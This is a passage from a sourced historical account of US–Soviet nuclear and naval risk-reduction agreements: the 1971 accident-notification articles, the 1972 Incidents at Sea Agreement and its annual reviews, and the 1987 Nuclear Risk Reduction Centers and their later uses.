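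Time is also a problem, because an intercontinental missile takes roughly half an hour to reach its target. If Moscow handled Hotline messages as fast as the Pentagon did in 1977, a notice and a reply would also take about half an hour, even if neither leader stopped to think. Article 3 seems better suited to unexplained events that last longer, such as persistent jamming or an unidentified object that is clearly not heading for a city.

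The qualifier in Articles 2 and 3, "could create a risk", leaves much to the notifying government's judgment, but the duties would be hard to carry out without a qualifier. Warning systems pick up satellites, debris and test rockets, and a duty to report every unidentified object could fill the Hotline with trivial messages. It is also unlikely that either government would have promised the other a full account of its nuclear accidents. The threshold is at least fairly low, since an event can require notice even if the government does not think war is likely.

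The term "immediately" is similarly vague. The agreement does not specify whether time is counted from when the event occurs, when a local commander learns of it or when the capital does. For an incident at a remote base or on a submarine, those moments could be hours apart.

### Launches that needed no notice

The duty in Article 4 is firmer because it depends on where a missile is heading. If one flew out of Soviet territory towards Alaska without notice, Washington could point to the radar track and ask for an explanation.

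Article 4 requires notice of a launch only if the missile will go beyond the launching country's territory and in the direction of the other party. Many ordinary tests failed one or both conditions. The Soviet Union could fire a missile several thousand kilometres east, from Kazakhstan to the Kamchatka peninsula, without it leaving Soviet territory. American sensors could detect the launch, but Moscow did not have to give notice. The United States fired missiles from California towards Kwajalein, an atoll in the Marshall Islands. Those flights left American territory but crossed the central Pacific, which is hardly in the direction of the Soviet Union.

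The article most clearly requires notice of a Soviet missile that would fly past Kamchatka into the ocean towards the United States. Other cases are harder to judge because the article does not define "direction" by an angle or a distance. Submarine launches from the high seas are also difficult to classify. The missile's flight begins outside national territory, so it is unclear whether it "will extend beyond" that territory in the sense the drafters intended.

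These omissions matter because an early warning system detects a launch first and can determine the missile's direction and range only as the flight continues. For the first minutes, a test missile that will land in Kamchatka may look much like one that will not. The rule depends on where the missile will land, which the observer doesn't yet know.

Article 4 covers only planned launches. An armed missile launched by mistake would fall under Article 2, but an unarmed test rocket that went off early or veered towards the other country might fall under neither article. In that case, the launching government could choose whether to explain, even though the other side's radar operators could not tell that the rocket was unarmed.

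Article 4 also does not say how far ahead the notice must come or what it must contain. International law requires parties to carry out agreements in good faith, and a notice that did not let the other side recognise the launch would be pointless. A message sent one minute before launch, giving neither time nor place, should therefore not be enough, though a literal reading might allow it. Even so, a government that wanted to give as little as possible had plenty of room to do so.

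The 1988 Launch Notification Agreement later closed most of this gap for long-range ballistic missiles. Its preamble, reprinted by Russian Life (2009), reaffirms the 1971 obligations, so the newer rule added to Article 4 rather than replacing it.

### Other incidents, and how to report them

Article 5 requires each side, in "other situations involving unexplained nuclear incidents", to act in ways that reduce the chance that the other will misinterpret its actions. The article does not list specific steps. A government investigating a mysterious explosion might, for example, avoid sending bombers into the air, or explain why it had done so, because the other side would see the bombers but might not know about the explosion.

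Under the same article, each party "may" inform the other or request information when it thinks this would help avert nuclear war. Governments could already do that, so the provision adds little in law. It may have had some diplomatic value, because an official asking about a strange event could cite an agreed procedure and sound less accusatory. As with Article 3, the other government has no express duty to answer.

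Article 6 requires the parties to make "primary use" of the Hotline for urgent information "in situations requiring prompt clarification". The word "primary" allows other routes if the line is down or an ambassador can act faster. Each government may send all other information, including routine launch notices, by any means it likes. That flexibility was convenient, but it left notices with no standard form and no single office to receive them.

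Article 7 commits the two sides to consult on how the agreement is working and to discuss amendments, but only "as mutually agreed". The agreement requires no annual meeting and creates no standing commission, so a government that suspected the other had failed to give a required notice could raise the matter and still not get a meeting.

Article 8 gives the agreement unlimited duration, and there is no withdrawal clause. Under the general rule in the Vienna Convention, a party may withdraw from such an agreement only if the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the agreement implies a right to do so, and it must give at least 12 months' notice. The 1987 and 1988 agreements avoid this uncertainty by expressly allowing withdrawal.

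## How did two rival navies agree on rules in 1972?

The 1971 agreement dealt with events that both governments hoped would never happen, but American and Soviet crews had been risking collisions at sea for years, often deliberately. Elmo Zumwalt, who commanded the USS *Dewey* in 1962 and later led the US Navy, called it "an extremely dangerous, but exhilarating, running game of chicken". He had played it against a Soviet frigate in the Baltic, according to a paper by the naval historian David Winkler in the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Conflict and Cooperation* (1996).

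Early encounters mostly took place near the Soviet coast, but in the mid-1960s the Soviet Navy began operating much farther from home, and its ships harassed American carrier groups around the world. They aimed weapons at American ships, fired flares, dazzled crews with searchlights and manoeuvred dangerously close. A carrier usually has to hold a steady course into the wind to launch aircraft, so even a small ship can disrupt a launch by getting in the way. The Americans harassed the Soviets too. Admiral Sergei Gorshkov, the Soviet Navy's commander, accused the United States of using warplanes to shadow and intimidate Soviet cargo ships, and Zumwalt admitted that "it took two to play the game".

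### From protests to a proposal

On 10 May 1967 the American destroyer USS *Walker* collided with a Soviet destroyer in the Sea of Japan. According to *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (Pedrozo 2012), which misdates the collisions to 1968, the *Walker* was trying to keep Soviet ships from disrupting flights from the carrier USS *Hornet*. Washington protested to the Soviet chargé d'affaires. The next day another Soviet destroyer hit the *Walker*, and Washington protested again.

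Gerald Ford, the Republican leader in the House of Representatives, wanted the government to consider letting the Navy fire on ships that behaved this way. President Johnson's administration instead proposed talks on "Safety on the Sea". Winkler's 1996 paper dates the proposal to 16 April 1968, though the Federation of American Scientists puts it in March. On 25 May, a Soviet Tu-16 bomber made several close passes by the carrier USS *Essex* in the Norwegian Sea, then crashed on another, killing its crew. The Soviet government still did not take up the proposal.

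Moscow finally agreed to talks on 10 November 1970, when Georgi Korniyenko of the Soviet Foreign Ministry told Boris Klosson, the American chargé in Moscow, that the "competent organs" were ready. Klosson offered Washington two possible explanations. The evening before, the British carrier *Ark Royal* and a Soviet destroyer had collided in the Mediterranean, and some of the Soviet crew had died. Moscow may also have wanted to make up for a quarrel over General Edward Scherrer, an American it was about to release after his plane had strayed into Soviet Armenia that October. Winkler dismisses the first explanation because no bureaucracy reacts overnight, and thinks the second explains only the timing.

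Winkler gives more weight to several longer-standing motives. The Soviet Navy had grown so quickly that it had put officers in their early thirties in command of new missile ships. At a reception in Leningrad in October 1971, a senior Soviet captain told Robert Congdon, an American delegate, that some of these men might lack the necessary maturity or shiphandling skill, and that this was one reason for inviting the Americans. The Soviet merchant fleet had also grown, from two million tons of capacity in 1945 to more than thirteen million by the early 1970s, and Western navies could easily have attacked or obstructed it. Finally, the Soviet Navy ranked low among the Soviet armed services, and an agreement would give it a direct relationship with its American counterpart, which no other Soviet service had.

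Much of the evidence for these motives is indirect. Congdon recalled the captain's words two decades later, and the captain may have chosen an explanation that would please the guests.

### Two rounds of talks

The negotiation was quick. Smith attributes this to its practical character, since naval staffs ran two nine-day sessions and kept them away from political attention. But the White House decided what the naval staffs could discuss. In February 1971 the National Security Council's *National Security Study Memorandum 119* (1971) ordered a study of the issues, particularly "the military and intelligence factors involved". Nixon issued a decision on the talks on 26 May.

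John Warner, then Under Secretary of the Navy, led the American delegation to Moscow in October. His instructions did not allow him to negotiate over encounters between aircraft, which mattered a good deal to the Soviets. The Soviets agreed to leave that subject for a later round, and the two delegation heads signed an *ad referendum* understanding, a provisional text that both governments still had to approve. According to the White House memoranda filed with *NSSM on US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Talks* (Sonnenfeldt, 1971), the understanding covered all the major American objectives, but Warner warned that Moscow would withhold final approval until a second round had dealt with its own concerns.

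Washington then had to decide what kind of commitment it wanted. *National Security Study Memorandum 140* (Kissinger, 1971) asked the agencies whether to make the provisional terms final before going further. It also asked what form an agreement should take, such as an understanding between the two navies or an agreement between the two governments. An understanding between navies might have been enough to stop captains from aiming guns at each other. But it would have depended mainly on the authority of the admirals who made it, and their successors could have dropped it more easily than an agreement between governments.

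The two countries chose an agreement between governments, probably encouraged by the coming summit. They announced Nixon's visit to Moscow in the same week as the first round of talks, according to the historian Richard Moss, writing for the U.S. Naval Institute. McKinney (2019), reviewing Winkler's *Incidents at Sea*, argues that the announcement gave the negotiations "urgency and legitimacy". The second round took place in Washington in May 1972, days before Nixon left. Warner, by then Secretary of the Navy, and Gorshkov signed the agreement in Moscow on 25 May. It was one of nearly a dozen signed at the summit and attracted much less attention than the missile treaties.

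The final text covers aircraft approaching other aircraft, as well as those approaching ships. Washington had therefore changed its position on a subject it had kept out of the first round, though Moscow made a larger concession.

### The argument over distances

The Soviet delegation wanted the agreement to set minimum distances between ships, and between aircraft and the ships or aircraft they approached. By the middle of the first round, this was the main point still in dispute.

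According to Winkler's 1996 paper, the Americans had two objections to a fixed distance. First, the same limit would have hindered American spying more than Soviet spying. American warships made hundreds of visits to foreign ports each year and let the public aboard, so the Soviets had plenty of chances to look at them. Soviet ships were much less accessible, so American intelligence officers often had to get close to them at sea. Second, an agreed distance might have set an awkward precedent in the international negotiations then under way on the law of the sea.

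Moscow accepted general rules of conduct, on the understanding that the two sides could return to the question of fixed distances later. Under the agreement, a joint committee would consider whether such distances were workable. The Soviets raised the matter again at later annual meetings, but the Americans never changed their position. Some American participants told Winkler that the Soviet proposal had probably been a sincere attempt to deal with a real danger.

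Leaving out the distances made agreement possible because the rest of the text didn't depend on them. Both navies could promise to stay "well clear" while disagreeing about how many metres that meant. But such a rule is harder to enforce. If a pilot passes 200 metres from a destroyer, the text gives the two sides no way to settle whether that was reckless or prudent.

Admiral Vladimir Komoyedov, who chaired the defence committee of the Russian parliament, was still complaining in 2016 that the agreement failed to specify how close the two sides could come. Moss thinks it may be time to set fixed distances, because radar and satellite navigation make a distance easy to measure, cameras make a violation easy to document, and modern sensors have reduced the need to come close. But some captains might treat the minimum as permission to come exactly that near, and a gap that is safe between two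 slow ships may be too small when a carrier turns at speed.

### What captains and pilots must do

The agreement first requires commanders to observe the letter and spirit of the international rules of the road, which tell ships how to avoid each other. Those rules assume that both captains want to avoid a collision and have little to offer when one of them is trying to frighten the other. The agreement therefore adds rules for warships:

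- Ships operating near each other must stay well clear, and must not hinder the movements of the other side's formations.
- A ship watching another must keep far enough away to avoid a collision, and must not manoeuvre in ways that embarrass or endanger the ship it is watching.
- Ships must not hinder vessels that are launching aircraft, landing them or taking on supplies.
- Ships must not simulate attacks by aiming weapons, launch objects towards passing ships or light up their bridges.
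- Pilots must use "the greatest caution and prudence" in approaching the other side's ships and aircraft. They must not simulate attacks, perform aerobatics over ships or drop hazardous objects near them.

The agreement does not forbid surveillance, which neither navy would have given up. It requires ships exercising with submerged submarines to signal that they are doing so, but it has no rules for two submarines that meet underwater. A submarine's safety depends on staying hidden, and a duty to keep clear would be hard to apply when each captain may be unaware of the other.

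Ships within sight of each other must signal what they intend to do. The two navies developed codes for this, and FAS's *Incidents at Sea* (2009) gives examples from a 2008 American instruction. "UY2" means a ship is preparing for missile exercises, and "ZL3" means it has received a signal but not understood it. Such codes help crews who have no common language and only a few minutes to avoid a collision.

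Two of the duties apply only in certain circumstances. A public warning is required when activities at sea endanger navigation or flight, a condition that leaves less to judgment than the qualifier in the 1971 agreement. The warning is due three to five days ahead only "as a rule", which allows shorter notice. After a collision or other incident, each navy must share information about it with the other through naval attachés, the officers who represent their navies at embassies abroad. Complaints could therefore go from one navy to the other without first becoming a dispute between foreign ministries.

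The two governments extended part of the agreement to civilian ships in a protocol signed in Washington on 22 May 1973. Each promised not to simulate attacks on the other's non-military ships. This partly addressed Gorshkov's complaint about the treatment of Soviet cargo vessels. But the protocol does not place merchant ships or fishing boats under the manoeuvring rules, a gap that Pedrozo cites as an argument against proposals for a US–China version.

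### A meeting every year

The agreement requires the two sides to meet every year to review how it is working. The protocol grew out of the first such meeting, in May 1973. According to Winkler's *Trust Began with a Lie* (2016), Vice Admiral J. P. Weinel, who led the American side, ordered the delegation to take no interest in secrets and to accept "that the Russians could be right".

The decision whether to hold a review seems to have been hardest in 1980. Soviet forces had invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, and the following spring the United States sent the USS *Harlan County* to watch Soviet anti-submarine exercises in the Barents Sea. The Americans counted six Soviet violations between 11 and 18 April and two more incidents by 26 April, and protested to the Soviet naval attaché. The head of the US Navy, Admiral Thomas Hayward, then considered postponing the review planned for 12 May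 in Moscow, and another admiral asked the Pentagon to approve a ninety-day delay if Hayward wanted one.

M. J. Cifrino, a Pentagon legal adviser, argued against delaying the review. He warned that a delay might let Moscow claim that the Americans had breached the agreement and that the two sides had to negotiate a new one. He also pointed out that the review was the place to seek redress for violations, so the *Harlan County* incidents were a reason to hold it. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) reports that the Pentagon accepted this argument and the delegation went to Moscow on schedule. Cifrino's case would have been weaker under an informal understanding, because skipping a meeting that neither side had promised to hold would not have been a breach.

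The Americans also showed their displeasure by refusing to attend lavish social events outside the capital. This annoyed the Soviet officers, who repeatedly pointed out that their navy had not invaded Afghanistan. The tours the Americans gave visiting Soviets also became more modest, going from New York and Newport in 1979 to the Smithsonian and a home and garden shop in Virginia in 1981.

The meetings also allowed officers to be unusually frank. Peter Schoette, an American diplomat who attended two of them in the mid-1980s, recalled a Soviet admiral admitting that a pilot had violated the agreement and promising to punish him. According to another U.S. Naval Institute article, which includes Schoette's account, the two sides kept the meetings out of the media. The admiral might have been less willing to admit fault in front of reporters.

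### Did the number of incidents fall?

Most American accounts agree that incidents became rarer after 1972, but the published figures are difficult to compare.

| Source | What it counts | Before the agreement | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedrozo, citing a 2009 article by Eric McVadon | "Incidents", with no definition | 100 a year | 40 a year, two years after the agreement took effect |
| Bogart, from the chronology in Winkler's book | Before 1972, hostile encounters between the United States and the Soviet Union or its clients; afterwards, reportable incidents with Soviet, Russian or Chinese forces | About 250 from 1945 to 1972, or roughly 9 a year | More than 300 from 1972 to about 2017, or roughly 7 a year |

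The two rows cannot be counts of the same thing, because at 100 incidents a year, two and a half years would produce the total that Bogart's *Book Review* reports for all of 1945–1972. Winkler's chronology presumably lists the more notable encounters, while the larger figure may include many minor ones. The chronology also adds Chinese cases after 1972, so it understates any fall in US–Soviet incidents. John Lehman, President Reagan's first Secretary of the Navy, said in 1985 that the frequency was "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s, according to the Federation of American Scientists, but gave no number.

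The agreement may not have caused all of the decline. American forces left Vietnam in 1973, so the two fleets probably had fewer reasons to crowd each other in Asian waters. Relations between the governments had improved by 1972, and both may have told their captains to avoid provocations. The young Soviet commanders who had worried their superiors were also gaining experience. But the attaché channel made it easier to complain about small incidents, which might have pushed the reported count up.

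Individual cases are better evidence than the totals. In October 1973 the two countries supported opposite sides in the Arab–Israeli war and had nearly 150 warships in the eastern Mediterranean. Pedrozo reports no serious incident between the two navies and partly credits the agreement. Improved relations can hardly explain the absence of serious incidents, but strict orders from Moscow and Washington might.

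The agreement's effect is clearer in 1983. On 1 September a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, KAL 007, near Sakhalin Island. When American and Japanese ships searched for the wreckage, Soviet ships harassed them. The United States protested through the agreement's procedure, and the harassment stopped, according to Winkler. Soviet officers discussed their conduct openly at the next review, in 1984.

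Lehman described a similar pattern in June 1983. When the Americans saw a form of harassment becoming common, they raised it at the annual meeting "and those practices stopped". The US Navy changed how its aircraft joined up with Soviet bombers after the Soviets objected. Lehman was then building a much larger fleet to confront the Soviet Navy, so he had little reason to exaggerate the Soviets' good behaviour.

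### The Black Sea and the Baltic

The agreement's rules applied on the high seas, but the most serious collisions of the later Cold War took place in Soviet territorial waters. On 12 February 1988 the US cruiser *Yorktown* and destroyer *Caron* sailed through those waters off Crimea to assert the right of innocent passage, which lets a ship cross another country's coastal waters if it does nothing threatening there. Two Soviet frigates deliberately bumped them, causing minor damage to the *Yorktown*.

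The annual review still proved useful, because it let the navies discuss what happened off Crimea even though they had no rule for it. At that summer's meeting, a Soviet admiral called such voyages "unnecessarily provocative". According to McKinney, Vice Admiral Henry Mustin, the American representative, agreed and recommended that the United States back off. In September 1989 the two governments issued a joint statement in Wyoming that recognised the right of innocent passage. McKinney describes an implicit bargain in which the Americans, having won recognition of the right, no longer needed to demonstrate it so provocatively.

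More recent cases have mostly involved aircraft. In April 2016 two Russian Su-24 attack aircraft repeatedly flew low and close past the destroyer USS *Donald Cook* in the Baltic. In February 2017 another Su-24 came within 200 yards of the USS *Porter* in the Black Sea, flying at 300 feet and more than 500 knots. That November a Russian fighter came within 50 feet of an American patrol aircraft. Winkler called the 2016 flybys "rare hiccups" in a 44-year record. They were still dangerous, because American rules require a captain to defend the ship against demonstrated hostile intent, and a captain has only seconds to judge the intent of a fast jet.

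In March 2023 the United States said that a Russian fighter had struck the propeller of an American surveillance drone over the Black Sea. Russia denied this. The 1972 rules would not have covered the drone, because they define military aircraft as manned.

The reviews continued after Russia seized Crimea in 2014. The U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021) records meetings between the two navies in June 2016, in July 2017 and, after a gap in 2020 because of the pandemic, in Moscow on 25 May 2021. The 2021 agenda included intercepts of one side's aircraft by the other's, which Warner had been unable to negotiate on fifty years earlier.

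### Shared profession or national advantage?

According to Rush's review, *Incidents at Sea*, Winkler attributes the agreement's success largely to a natural bond between seafarers of different countries, which helps to keep incidents down. The Hampton Roads Naval Museum (2018) similarly credits the decision to have naval officers manage the agreement instead of career diplomats. The officers who reviewed incidents knew how ships handle, and some might have to enforce the rules at sea. Soviet officers also seem to have valued the professional connection. When Warner's delegation landed in Moscow in 1971, its hosts promised that it would avoid the usual hindrances because the navy was in charge.

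Yuan Zhang, a historian at Wuhan University, is more sceptical. In *Beyond Competition*, the Wilson Center's summary of a talk, Zhang argues from American records that both governments cared more about reducing incidents in ways that suited their other strategic and tactical aims. In Zhang's view, the agreement did not ease tension between the two countries and "merely changed the form of confrontation".

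The documents support much of what Zhang says about motives. Washington weighed its intelligence interests before the talks and again between the two rounds, and it rejected fixed distances partly to protect its spying. Winkler himself lists prestige and the safety of a vulnerable merchant fleet among the Soviet motives. The two historians therefore seem to disagree more about how much the agreement achieved than about why the governments signed it.

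The 1972 agreement was meant to change the form of confrontation, so it seems too dismissive to say it "merely" did so. The two fleets kept following and spying on each other, as the agreement allowed. But a ship that shadows another from a safe distance is much less likely to start a war than one that aims its guns at the other and cuts across its bow.

The Soviet side of the story is still poorly documented. McKinney criticises Winkler for using almost no Russian sources, and Zhang's argument also relies on American records. McKinney asks whether Soviet officials accepted that their captains were usually the ones breaking the rules of the road, or believed, like the Americans, that the other side was almost always at fault.

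## How did a 1985 summit statement become the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers?

By the early 1980s Washington and Moscow had a teletype link for their leaders and an annual meeting for their admirals, but neither government had an office whose daily job was to keep nuclear misunderstandings from becoming crises. In 1982 the American senators Sam Nunn, Henry Jackson and John Warner introduced an amendment requiring the Pentagon to study several ways of reducing the risk of a nuclear confrontation, including "crisis control centers". Warner had signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement ten years earlier as Secretary of the Navy.

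### The Pentagon's doubts

Secretary of Defense Caspar Weinberger answered in April 1983. According to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (1984), he recommended four other measures, including facsimile machines for the Hotline and a direct link between the two militaries. The Pentagon thought a multinational centre in a neutral country was unworkable and an American–Soviet one premature. It suggested that experience with the military link might later show how to make a centre safe enough. Moscow was unenthusiastic about the military link too.

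The Pentagon feared that Soviet officials would use a centre to spy or spread false information, and that an extra layer of officials would slow urgent decisions. It also worried that Moscow would gain a recognised role in any crisis, including those its involvement would make worse. The fear of spying and false information applied mainly to a centre where Americans and Soviets worked side by side. William Perry, a former Pentagon official, had described such a design, with two jointly staffed stations in Washington and Moscow, according to *Next Steps in the Creation of an Accidental Nuclear War Prevention Center*, a 1983 Stanford paper.

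Perry also sat on a working group that Nunn and Warner had set up, along with James Schlesinger, a former Secretary of Defense, and Brent Scowcroft, a former national security adviser. In its report of 23 November 1983, the group proposed a separate centre in each capital, staffed around the clock and connected by a direct link. Each side would post liaison officers to the other's centre as a first step towards joint staffing.

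The autumn of 1983 was unusually dangerous. The Soviet Union shot down the Korean airliner on 1 September, its warning system falsely reported five American missiles on 26 September, and in November a NATO exercise called Able Archer 83 led Moscow to raise its own readiness. Gottemoeller and Zhukov (2023), in *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*, argue that these events gave more momentum to the senators' idea, which they had proposed a year earlier. The shooting down of the airliner may well have done so, but Washington learned of the false alarm only years later.

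In February 1984 Nunn introduced a Senate resolution supporting the centres. It listed five possible functions, three of which concerned nuclear threats from terrorists or other third parties. The other two were exchanging information about military activities that might be misunderstood in a crisis, and discussing nuclear doctrines and forces. The State Department asked to put off the idea until the two governments had explored Weinberger's four measures. The committee backed the resolution anyway and warned that time might be running out.

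### Twenty-two months from statement to signature

The joint statement that Reagan and Gorbachev issued in Geneva on 21 November 1985 committed the two sides only "to study the question at the expert level" when it came to risk reduction centres (Reagan Library, 1985). This wording was cautious compared with their outright agreement, in the same statement, to open consulates in New York and Kiev. The experts also had to take account of the arms talks in Geneva, which gave either side a reason to slow down if those talks went badly.

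Other lines in the statement produced no agreement. For example, the leaders said they were willing to work for results in the Vienna talks on conventional forces in Europe, which ended in 1989 without one. The centres were set up, as the U.S. Department of State's chronology shows.

| Step | Date | Time since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva joint statement | 21 November 1985 | – |
| First informal meeting of experts, Geneva | 5–6 May 1986 | 5½ months |
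| Second informal meeting of experts, Geneva | 25 August 1986 | 3½ months |
| Reykjavik summit: leaders agree to open formal negotiations | 11–12 October 1986 | 7 weeks |
| First formal round, Geneva | 13 January 1987 | 3 months |
| Second formal round, Geneva | 3–4 May 1987 | 3½ months |
| Signature, Washington | 15 September 1987 | 4½ months |
| Centres begin operating | 1 April 1988 | 6½ months |

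The delegations met on only six days, so most of the 22 months was spent on waiting and on work inside each government. The leaders also had to intervene a second time, at Reykjavik, where they failed to agree on deep cuts in nuclear weapons but were satisfied with the experts' progress and turned the study into a negotiation.

Richard Perle, an Assistant Secretary of Defense, and Robert Linhard, a special assistant to Reagan, led the American delegation in the final round. Ambassador Aleksei Obukhov led the Soviet one, according to the Reagan Library. Perle was among the administration's best-known arms-control sceptics, and his department had resisted the centres in 1983. His support probably made the agreement easier to sell in Washington.

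As in 1971, the two governments did not wait for a bigger agreement. Shultz and Shevardnadze signed the text twelve weeks before Reagan and Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty, which eliminated both countries' ground-launched intermediate- and shorter-range missiles. At the signing with Shultz, Shevardnadze thanked Nunn and Warner by name, a rare compliment from a Soviet foreign minister to US senators.

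### What the negotiators left out

The signed agreement does not provide for joint staffing, liaison officers, planning for nuclear terrorism or dialogue on doctrine. Supporters of the centres had given up some of this before the experts first met. *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Blechman and Krepon, 1986) called for separate centres that each country would staff itself. It proposed letting liaison officers from the other side's embassy visit, but only under escort. Barry Blechman had been a member of the senators' working group.

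It is less clear who removed the rest. Gottemoeller and Zhukov write that several American commentators suspected the Reagan administration of narrowing the proposal to limit Congress's influence over the talks. As evidence against this, they cite CIA reports that the American delegation suggested "various roles for such centers", including notices of military exercises, and that the Soviet delegation insisted on keeping to nuclear matters.

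Both accounts may be partly right. The CIA reports are good evidence that Moscow blocked notices of conventional exercises, though they give only the American view. But they do not show that the administration pressed hard for the broader functions, and the Pentagon had argued in 1983 against a centre that would discuss crises.

### Two offices and a dedicated link

Each government controls its own centre and chooses the staff without needing the other's approval. This met the Pentagon's concern about spying, because no Soviet officer would work inside the American centre.

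Protocol I of the agreement lists what the centres must carry. In 1987 the list had only two items, notices of missile launches under Article 4 of the Accidents Measures Agreement and those under the Incidents at Sea Agreement. It did not include the 1971 duties to report nuclear accidents and unidentified objects, so the most alarming messages still belonged on the Hotline.

Launch notices now went to a single office, and the two sides had to agree on the notices' scope and format, which the 1971 agreement had left open. Either side may also send other messages "as a display of good will", and all messages are confidential unless both sides agree otherwise.

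Protocol II specifies the equipment. The centres exchange faxes over two satellite circuits, one through the international Intelsat system and the other through the Soviet Statsionar system. Both ends must use fax machines of the same make and model, running at 4,800 bits per second. As on the Hotline, the encryption keys come on floppy disks and each side writes in its own language. A separate typed connection, called an orderwire, lets the operators announce faxes and sort out problems.

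The negotiators copied most of this design from the Hotline as upgraded in 1984. The protocol calls for the same type of equipment and the same maintenance procedures, and the United States supplied the Soviet side's equipment at Soviet expense. Borrowing a tested design probably helps explain why the talks took so few days.

Representatives of the two centres must meet at least once a year, but only to discuss how the centres are functioning. This is narrower than the navies' annual review, where officers could argue about a particular pilot's conduct. Blechman and Krepon had wanted much more senior meetings, with the foreign and defence ministers setting the centres' agenda each year.

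Reagan placed the American centre in the State Department. The White House's *National Security Decision Directive* (1988) required the centre to keep a 24-hour watch and barred it from any role in managing crises. H. Allen Holmes, an Assistant Secretary of State, became the first director, with a deputy staff director from the Pentagon, according to the Reagan Library (1988). The Soviet Union put its centre in the Ministry of Defence, so American diplomats sent launch notices directly to the ministry that ran the Soviet warning system.

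### Why an emergency line needs ordinary traffic

The American centre exchanged 1,800 messages with Moscow in its first year, about five a day. The Hotline was used on only eleven known occasions during the Cold War.

Tests can show that a machine works, but not whether the people receiving a message will understand it and know who needs it. According to Gottemoeller and Zhukov, a government using such a channel needs someone to quickly receive the message, process it and send it to the right agencies. Staff who handle treaty notices every day practise each step with real content. The agreed formats also help, because officials approve them in advance, so watch officers don't need a superior's permission for each notice.

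In response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, Washington raised its forces to DEFCON 3, a heightened state of alert that Russian officers might have mistaken for preparation for war. The military link to Moscow was down because it ran through the Pentagon, which the hijackers had hit. Deputy Secretary of State Richard Armitage used the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers to tell Moscow about the alert and added, "This is not directed at Russia".

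No agreement required that message. Armitage could send it because Protocol I allows voluntary messages and because an officer in Moscow was certain to be on duty. A 2023 article in TIME describes the link as the only remaining line to Moscow. That is probably an exaggeration, since Vladimir Putin was the first foreign leader to telephone President George W. Bush and offer help. Nor can anyone know whether Russia would have misread the alert without the message. But the case is close to what the senators' 1984 resolution proposed, an exchange of information about military activities that might be misunderstood.

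### New agreements on an old line

Article 2 lets the two governments change the list of notices as they reach new agreements. This proved useful because later negotiators did not have to design a new channel each time. The INF Treaty and the Launch Notification Agreement added notices within months of the centers' opening. Nonpro Archive's *Agreement on Reciprocal Advance Notification of Major Strategic Exercises* (1990) describes another addition, under which each side gives at least 14 days' notice of one major exercise with heavy bombers each year. In 1986 Moscow had resisted notices of exercises, but these involved strategic forces and so kept to the nuclear matters it had insisted on.

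The centres then began to carry notices under treaties on nuclear tests, chemical weapons and conventional forces in Europe. After the Soviet Union broke up, the American centre opened links with Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine. By its tenth anniversary it had handled 15,000 notices under nearly twenty agreements.

In June 2013, the United States and Russia agreed that each could use the centres to ask the other about cyber incidents of national concern, according to the White House's *U.S.-Russian Cooperation on Information and Communications Technology Security*. They also agreed to a separate voice line between the American cybersecurity coordinator and a senior Russian security official, which they would integrate into the Hotline.

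Accounts of the 2016 presidential election often confuse the Hotline with the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center line. On 31 October, eight days before the vote, the Obama administration warned Moscow about malicious cyber activity aimed at state election systems. Russia Matters' *U.S.-Russian and Multilateral Agreements to Prevent War* lists this warning as a use of the Hotline. NBC Philadelphia calls the channel the "Red Phone" but gives its formal name as the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center line.

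The evidence strongly suggests that the message went over the link between the centres rather than the leaders' line. CyberScoop reports this, and VOA cites the *New York Times* and a *Washington Post* columnist to the same effect. McClure (2016), in *The U.S. Response to Russian Pre-Election Meddling*, expressly warns readers not to confuse the two. The Senate Intelligence Committee, which investigated the interference, calls the channel the "cyber hotline", a name that could fit either. But it obtained the messages from the State Department, which houses the American centre.

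The committee counted eight messages, four from each side, of which only three had any substance. The Americans raised the scanning of state election systems and later sent technical details. The Russians denied any connection and said they had suffered some of the same activity.

American officials disagreed about what the choice of channel meant. A senior official told the *Washington Post* that using it was "part of the messaging", which suggests the administration wanted to show how serious the matter was. Susan Rice, Obama's national security adviser, told the committee that it was not an escalation. Russian officials had often complained that Washington did not use official channels, and this was an official channel.

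It is hard to tell what effect the message had, because Obama had already warned Putin in person in September and Rice had given the Russian ambassador a written warning on 7 October. McClure found no evidence of systematic interference with the vote count, but the leaks of stolen e-mails that damaged Hillary Clinton's campaign had already been going on for months. The channel kept working after relations worsened. According to Russia Matters, the working group on cyber security that the two governments created in 2013 stopped meeting after the Ukraine crisis began in 2014, but the line still carried messages in both directions two years later.

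### A post office for treaties?

The American centre, which Washington renamed the National and Nuclear Risk Reduction Center in 2021, occupies a windowless room on the fifth floor of the State Department. A handful of officers are on duty at any time. They exchange test messages with Moscow every two hours, over both satellites and undersea cables. The centre has two backup sites, works in six languages and deals with more than fifty countries and organisations.

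Critics complain that the centers just relay treaty messages, when the senators had wanted a place to head off crises. Blechman himself titled a 1988 article on the agreement "A Minimal Reduction of a Major Risk".

Gottemoeller, who oversaw arms control as an Under Secretary of State, and Zhukov reply that carrying notices was always the core of the plan. They have good evidence. Blechman and Krepon wrote in 1986 that the centres should start as a clearing house for information and should never try to settle a dispute during a crisis. FAS's *The New Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* describes Nunn and Warner as wanting the centres, in normal times, to carry launch notices and reports of accidents and naval incidents.

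The reply is less convincing about what the centers were supposed to do next. Blechman and Krepon expected the two staffs to move on to joint planning for nuclear terrorism, but the agreement never required this. Gottemoeller and Zhukov also concede that the number of notices does not show that the risk of war has fallen.

The centres also depend on governments having notices to send. In 2022 the American centre handled about 5,000 notices, and roughly two-fifths of them concerned New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023. Officials told TIME later that year that Russian notices would probably fall below a tenth of their 2019 level. The treaty expired in February 2026, although both governments must still announce missile launches. The two-hourly tests still confirm that someone is on duty in Moscow, but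 the staff there have much less real information to translate and pass on.

Some members of Congress want to write the American centre into law through a bill, H.R. 8086, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). The centre's place in the State Department now rests on presidential directives, which a later president could change. But a president could not simply close it, because the 1987 agreement requires the United States to keep a centre in Washington unless it gives Moscow twelve months' notice that it is ending the agreement.

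## How did missile launch notification become a general duty in 1988?

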